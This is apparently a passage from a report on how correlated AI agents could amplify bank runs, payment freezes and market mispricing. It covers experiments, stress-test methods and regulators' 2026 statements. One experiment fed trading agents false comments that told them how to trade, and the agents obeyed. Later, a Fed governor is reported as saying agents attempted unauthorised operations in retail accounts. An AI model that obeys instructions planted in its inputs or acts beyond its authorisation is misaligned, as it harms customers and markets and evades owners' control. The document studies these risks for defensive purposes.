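Ross and colleagues measured actions more directly. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap and compared what was left.

Correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the group's average could not fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, which modellers can use as a starting value for agents that trade.

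This value may be too high because Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the randomness that would make two real agents differ. The link with capability is also less certain than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. Weaker models may also appear less correlated simply because their answers are more erratic.

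The researchers then put three of the models into a simulated market, one at a time, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When every trader was an AI, the average pricing error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The model that traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value had the smallest error.

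False news reversed the result. In every round, all the agents read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The pricing error in a market of only AI traders was then five to seven times the error in a market of only random traders. When the agents read a mixture of ordinary comments instead, every order they placed pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet.

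But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value. Obeying instructions in a news feed is a security flaw, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the agents' similarity. Ross and colleagues ran only three simulations for each condition and never mixed the models in one market. The test shows what can happen when every agent trusts the same bad source, but it doesn't rule out that using different models would help.

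Results from simulated markets may also be hard to turn into one fixed rule. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that markets with LLM traders can vary widely in behaviour, which makes it hard to predict whether a price bubble will form.

### The case against worrying about monoculture

Some evidence suggests that AI agents could make markets calmer. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that language models herded less than finance professionals in trading experiments, meaning they were less likely to follow earlier traders against their own information. If people panic because they see others selling, an agent that relies on its own information could help stop a cascade.

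This finding conflicts less with the evidence of similarity than it may seem to, because less herding weakens the feedback between agents but leaves their common response to news. These are separate parameters in a model, and one experiment doesn't justify setting both to zero.

Evidence that people copy the models' errors is also weak so far. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on a forecasting website both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

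*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mainly discusses hiring, where critics fear that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected by every firm that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so a shared algorithm may change who is left without a job but not how many.

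They take the loss of information more seriously. Several algorithms with different errors can find good candidates that one algorithm would miss. But a designer could combine those algorithms into one that everyone uses, and in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, the combined algorithm chose better candidates than the separate ones did. A single shared system can also be easier to inspect and correct. Competition limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding information that its rivals' common algorithm ignores.

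These are good arguments about hiring, but the main one does not carry over to a payment freeze. Only one firm can hire a given person, so firms with the same ranking are forced to make different choices. Nothing comparable stops every bank from hoarding. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit, noting that every film award jury could give its prize to the same actor. They leave fields structured differently from hiring, such as medicine, to later work.

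Combining models helps less with hoarding too. A combined model might raise fewer false alarms than any single one, but all the banks would act on each alarm together. If a shared model reduces each bank's hoarding from 10 per cent of days to 2 per cent, payments freeze completely on 2 per cent of days. With three independent agents that each hoard on 10 per cent of days, they freeze completely on only 0.1 per cent. The shared model therefore makes a complete freeze 20 times as likely, even though it is better for each bank.

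AI agents that start by making the same choice can spread out once that choice becomes overloaded and more expensive. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which 50 AI agents choose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same company, which was also the most common first choice of Claude and Gemini agents. That company could not carry everything and its price rose, so the agents moved to other companies, including new ones with no customer ratings.

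This experiment includes the mixture of models that FRAIL lacks. Dividing the shippers among models from three AI developers had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became. Showing shippers how much capacity each company had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the information a platform gives its users matters more than which models they use.

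Freight and banking have different outcomes because of how agents' choices affect one another. A haulage company becomes a worse option as it gets crowded, so agents spread out. A bank becomes a worse place to keep money as depositors leave, so the remaining depositors are pushed to leave too. Telling agents that a company is full therefore sends them elsewhere, but telling depositors that others have withdrawn may cause a run.

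The argument against worrying about similar responses is persuasive where agents compete for something scarce, and similarity can be useful where everyone has accurate information. The argument is weakest for runs and payment freezes, where each agent's defensive step gives the others a reason to take the same step.

### From experiments to a response rule

The three-bank example depends on how often the agents at A, B and C would all hoard in response to the same news, and none of these studies measures that. Until someone measures it, a modeller can try a range of correlations. Suppose each agent still hoards on 10 per cent of bad-news days, and the agents either switch together or decide independently.

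| Correlation between two agents | Reason to try this value | Chance that all three hoard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent agents, for comparison | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | An assumed value for weak similarity | 2.1% |
| 0.48 | Trading habits in Ross and colleagues | 4.9% |
| 0.77 | Forecast errors in Spiro, probably too high | 7.7% |

The values from the two studies describe trading and forecasting, so they are only placeholders for values that describe hoarding. The 10 per cent is also a guess. For most of the probabilities tested in Aldasoro and Desai's experiment, the cash manager held back small payments in every run. If A, B and C all faced the same situation, the chance that all three would hold back could be close to 100 per cent, whatever correlation the modeller had chosen.

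Testing the banks' own agents would be better. An analyst could give each agent its bank's real instructions and balance sheet, show all three the same 300 bad-news scenarios, and count how often each one hoards and how often they all do. Suppose each agent hoards in 30 scenarios and all three do so in 12. The chance of a freeze is then about 4 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 7 per cent. In the model used for the table, this corresponds to the agents making the same decision together on about 39 per cent of bad-news days and deciding independently on the rest.

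The scenarios have to differ, because running one scenario 300 times would show how random the agents are but not which kinds of news affect all of them. It is also useful to hide what the other banks are doing, as in the test suggested earlier. The difference between the results with and without that information measures how far the agents react to one another. The modeller can then enter this effect into the model separately from the agents' shared reaction to the news.

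Wording needs to be tested like any other input. Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with words such as "important" and "time-sensitive" and got the same answer every time, which suggests that the choice of word didn't affect that one decision. Nobody has reported such a test for the warning about heavy withdrawals in FRAIL. An analyst could remove the warning, or add a sentence saying that the bank can pay everyone who stays, and measure how much the withdrawal probability changes.

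DeepSeek, the only model whose bank always survived, ran at low reasoning effort because at high effort it often failed to finish its answers. Its calm responses may come from the model, the setting or both. A bank that changed this setting to save money could unintentionally change how its agent behaves in a crisis.

Newer models may respond more alike than older ones, or less. The trading results suggest that similarity grows with capability. But in the naming game, models that reason step by step agreed less often than others when the game rewarded different choices, so better reasoning may help agents avoid matching each other once they know they should. Aldasoro and Desai repeated their main scenarios with GPT-5 and got results consistent with those from o3, so at least some behaviour stays the same when the model changes.

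Most of the models in these experiments are older or smaller than the best ones available by the end of 2026, and even the FRAIL results apply to particular versions. If A, B and C use the same provider, one update could change all three agents at once. The banks would need to rerun the 300 scenarios on the new version before it handles any payments.

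## Testing whether a result survives a change of behaviour

Once analysts know how agents respond, or have settled on a plausible range, they can rerun a finished model with those responses included. Some conclusions will change and others won't, and a bank or regulator needs to know which before acting on them. The check has five steps:

1. Reproduce the result with behaviour held fixed.
2. List what each participant could change within the time the model covers, and how quickly.
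3. Switch on the responses one at a time, then together.
4. Vary how strongly the responses are correlated.
5. Report the range of results and the conclusions that stay the same throughout.

### The procedure applied to the three banks

In the clearing calculation where failure itself destroys no value, a faulty AI credit model costs A 28. With behaviour fixed, A fails, B loses 6 and C loses 2. An analyst should be able to reproduce these figures from the balance sheets alone. Two quick tests catch many mistakes. A shock of zero should cause no losses, and in this kind of model the losses of shareholders and depositors should add up to the shock.

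The list of possible responses depends on the time available. Suppose the model covers one day, when all the debts between the banks fall due. A's depositors could withdraw their money, within minutes if software acts for them. The agents that manage cash at B and C could stop paying within seconds. The central bank could lend the same day, though probably not in the first few minutes. Finding new shareholders would take weeks, so the analyst can leave that out.

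When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, almost a quarter of the bank's funding, and another $100 billion was due to leave the next day (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025, *Measuring the stability of the banking system*). At that pace, A would pay out about 12 on the first day, which its cash of 20 would cover. A one-day model would miss the requests for another 30 on the second day.

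The list may also leave out responses that nobody has thought of. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think, but people may not be able to reliably predict what the agents will do. If he is right, the analyst should not only ask a bank's staff what its agent would do, but also add to the list anything the agent does in tests, however odd.

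We can add two responses to the three-bank example. In the first rerun, A's depositors withdraw all 50, and A meets these withdrawals before it pays other banks. A spends its cash and sells its remaining loans, recorded at 32, for 70 per cent of that value. The sale adds 9.6 to the loss and leaves about 12 to pay the 40 that A owes B and C. In the second rerun, there is no run, but the agents at B and C delay every payment until the next day, then pay as usual. The third rerun combines both responses.

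| Conclusion | Behaviour fixed | A's depositors run | B and C hold back payments | Both | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that loses most on its loans to A | B | B | B | B | Yes |
| Bank whose trouble costs the others most | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| Bank whose trouble stops most payments today | A | A | C | Tie | No |
| Banks that fail | A | All three | A | All three | No |
| Total loss | 28 | 37.6 | 28 | 37.6 | No |
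| Debts between banks paid today, out of 90 | 82 | 59 | 23 | 0 | No |
| Remedy that prevents every failure and gets all 90 paid today | 18 of extra capital for A | Capital and an emergency loan | Capital and a human override | All three | No |

The second and third rows compare a loss of 28 at A with the same loss at B or at C. When the two unaffected banks hold back payments, a loss at C stops the most payments, because A, which owes 40, is then one of the banks holding back. About 82 of the 90 owed goes unpaid, compared with 67 when the loss is at A.

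Each response causes a different problem, so the remedy changes too. Extra capital of 18 would keep A solvent if nobody reacted. In a run, A would also need to borrow against its loans at full value, since selling them cheaply would make it insolvent again. Neither measure gets money out of B and C if their agents are still waiting, so someone at B and C must be able to overrule the agents.

The analyst should also test the numbers assumed for each response. In a full run on A, B fails whatever price A gets for its loans. C fails only if the loans sell for less than about 73 per cent of their recorded value, so the analyst should report C's failure as a possibility rather than a firm prediction.

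To see the effect of correlation, suppose each of A's thousands of depositors has a 30 per cent chance of withdrawing. If they decide independently, about 15 of their 50 in deposits leaves the bank, A's cash covers it, and B and C survive. If their agents all decide together, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 50 leaves and all three banks fail. The average withdrawal is 15 in both cases, and the average total loss rises only from 28 to about 31. An analyst who reported only the average would hide the most important change, which is the added risk that all three banks fail.

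Different kinds of response can also be correlated. If a run happens on 30 per cent of bad days and the banks' agents hold back payments on 10 per cent, both happen on 3 per cent of bad days when the two are independent. The figure could be as high as 10 per cent if the same news always triggers both.

In the final report, the analyst could say with some confidence that B is the bank most exposed to A, but not how many banks would fail. The analyst should give the total loss as a range of 28 to 38, with the assumptions behind each end. Any recommendation to give A more capital needs a warning that the extra capital is enough only if nobody reacts.

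### Warning signs in a finished analysis

Readers can spot some weaknesses without rerunning the model. For example, if total losses don't exceed the initial shock in any scenario, as in clearing without default costs, nothing the participants do in the model can destroy value.

A result is also open to doubt if the model applies a single response rule to every participant. *System-wide stress testing*, a 2026 report to the G7 group of large economies by Banque de France and the Bank of England, warns that averaging participants' behaviour dampens overreactions and feedback loops. In the earlier gridlock example, if one bank in three spends its reserves, the amount settled could be 90 or only 50, depending on which bank it is.

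The model's time step can also be too long to capture how fast agents act. If a model recalculates once a day but agents move deposits in minutes, a run could be over before the first recalculation. A long time step can also mislead in the other direction, by giving every bank time to respond before the next loss arrives. A simple test is to shorten the time step and see whether the results change.

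Finally, the ranking of nodes may flip when the analyst assumes a different response or measures damage differently, as it does between A and C in the table. A regulator who had supervised only A closely would then be unprepared for trouble at C. When the ranking is this unstable, it is safer to protect every node that ranks first under at least one plausible assumption.

### How authorities include reactions now

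The model by Covi and Škrinjarić, which the Bank of England published as a staff paper in August 2025, goes a long way towards the third step. It uses detailed data on the loans, securities and funding of seven major British banks for every quarter from early 2015 to early 2024. Each simulation draws a set of defaults by the banks' borrowers and a set of withdrawals by those who fund the banks. The two are correlated, partly because some of the same firms appear on both sides. The banks' income absorbs some of the losses, and then the reactions begin:

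- If a bank falls below its capital or leverage buffers, other banks and financial firms withdraw short-term funding.
- A weakened bank pays more to borrow, and the cost also depends on how distressed the market is.
- A bank sells assets if its leverage rises well above its historical level or its cash falls below a target. In a severe fire sale, it spreads the sales over time.

Banks' average chance of defaulting within a year was 0.7 per cent over the whole period. It peaked at 1.2 per cent in early 2020 and was 0.3 per cent in early 2024. Amplification, including the banks' own reactions, accounted for about a third of this risk, so a model without it would give an average nearer 0.5 per cent.

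The one-third figure is a share of default risk, not of losses. For losses, Covi and Škrinjarić use the level that simulated losses exceed only 1 per cent of the time. At that level, direct losses on loans and securities averaged £87 billion, or about 69 per cent of the total, and fire sales added £23 billion, or 18 per cent. Reactions did not always make things worse, because selling assets sometimes raised a bank's capital ratios by more than the fall in prices reduced them.

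These banks react by a rule that never changes. Covi and Škrinjarić chose simple rules and left out strategic choices, in which each bank considers what the others will do. Their finding that a shortage of cash was the least likely cause of default is worth retesting with faster depositors, because it depends on the banks' large cash reserves and on fairly moderate withdrawals. At the 1 per cent level, withdrawals fell from 10 per cent of withdrawable deposits in 2015 to 6 per cent in 2024. Silicon Valley Bank lost several times that share in a day, although it depended unusually heavily on uninsured deposits from one industry. Covi and Škrinjarić did test a scenario like the 2008 crisis, in which withdrawals could reach £850 billion, about as much as the 30-day liquidity rules assume.

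The European Central Bank has added the reactions of investors and financial institutions to an existing stress test. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the banks' results under the European Banking Authority's adverse scenario. Its model covers 96 banks, 21,000 investment funds, and insurers grouped by country. When asset prices fall, investors take money out of the funds. In each round, institutions with spare cash lend to those that are short. Any that still need cash redeem fund shares or sell securities, which pushes prices down further. The rounds continue until the additional losses are close to zero.

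The scenario directly reduced the banks' core capital ratio, which compares their highest-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets, by 2.39 percentage points. The reactions reduced it by another 0.29 points, making the fall 12 per cent larger. Fire sales by investment funds caused much of the extra loss, so a supervisor who looked only at banks would have missed an important source of it.

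The 12 per cent figure probably understates what could happen in a panic, because the model assumes that institutions with spare cash will lend it to those that need it, when they might hoard it instead. Assumptions about hedging, the contracts banks use to offset market losses, matter even more. If banks had hedged 10 percentage points less of their market risk, their capital ratio would have fallen by a further 0.40 points on average, which is more than the effect of contagion. Grassi and colleagues note that hedging positions can change quickly.

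Both models are what the report to the G7 calls top-down, because the authority decides how everyone in the model behaves. The authority can rerun such models quickly when conditions change. In a bottom-up exercise, the authority gives firms a scenario and asks what they would do. The Bank of England ran its first bottom-up exercise across the financial system between June 2023 and November 2024. French authorities began a similar exercise in October 2025, which asks for day-by-day information on cash.

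The British exercise exposed errors that no firm could have found alone. Firms generally overestimated both how much new repo lending (loans backed by securities) would be available to them and how much extra collateral clearing houses would demand. The first error can happen when B and C each plan to borrow 10 from the other in a crisis, since both plans look sound until someone compares them.

Banque de France and the Bank of England point out that firms may check their answers to a voluntary exercise less carefully than a mandatory report, and that important foreign firms may not take part. A hybrid exercise uses firms' answers to set the response rules and a central model to calculate how the responses interact. This seems the best of the three designs for AI agents, provided that each firm runs its agent through the scenario instead of having a manager guess what the agent would do.

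### What officials said about AI agents in 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that firms using advanced AI to trade might take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. In March 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, according to the Bank's record of the meeting. A major reason was that firms thought the technology too unpredictable for their most important work.

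The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, as the technology improved. It also cautioned against leaving the matter to firms, because a bank that gains from using an agent may not consider the harm to everyone else, such as sharper market moves. The committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Later statements sounded more concerned but did not reverse the spring finding. At the end of June, Sarah Breeden said that trading agents might require new regulation, as Constantin reported. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* still found that trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. It described the risks from agents as less immediate than those from cyberattacks, and in some cases more speculative. But the Bank also asked whether regulators could see and contain agents' collective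 behaviour.

In November, according to Business Quarter, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. But it warned that widespread use could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving less time to respond, even if every agent worked as its owner intended. The Bank of England added in its November report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

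The autumn survey of British firms helps explain the change in tone. Agents with broad autonomy were still rare, but 46 per cent of firms had agents that could act within defined limits and 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy. Even a tightly restricted agent could contribute to a payment freeze if it is allowed to hold back payments.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) on 16 November. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he warned that traders might rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, and that this could lead to herding.

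Barr also said agents could compress a bank run into minutes. According to 信報財經新聞, an agent might detect a better interest rate or a sign of market trouble and immediately move its customer's money. Large banks had already found agents attempting unauthorised operations in retail accounts. Barr called for customers to give explicit consent to particular actions and for technical limits on what agents can do.

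*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that AI agents will sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. Inertia may be the weaker protection, because it slows a run only while people have to decide for themselves. A customer who has already told an agent to keep their money safe doesn't need to do anything when a run starts. Technical barriers should hold up better, and some financial institutions have strengthened them by restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts.

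Neither Barr nor the Bank of England estimated how likely such a run is, so their warnings don't provide a withdrawal rate for a model. They are still a reason to test withdrawals that happen within minutes. In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) emphasised a different danger, that firms rely heavily on a small group of outside providers.

### Which exercises include AI agents

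Project Logos is the only official exercise described here that has AI agents as participants. In it, the Bank of England and the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements put agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The project was still under way in November.

| Exercise | Who reacts | What determines the reactions | AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
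| Covi and Škrinjarić's model | Banks and those who fund them | Rules set by the modellers | No |
| Grassi and colleagues' analysis | Banks, funds and insurers | Rules set by the modellers | No |
| Britain's first system-wide exercise | Financial firms | Firms' own plans | No |
| Project Logos | Simulated portfolio managers | Language models | Yes |

The Bank of England is also working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests. Those tests focus on disruption that hits many firms or their suppliers at once, so they are better suited to testing an outage than a correlated change in strategy.

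Project Logos could eventually give modellers a measured response rule for trading. That rule would not cover agents that manage deposits or payments, because a portfolio manager decides what to buy and sell, not whether to leave a bank or withhold money it owes. For the run and the payment freeze in the three-bank example, the analyst would still have to test the agents that make those decisions.
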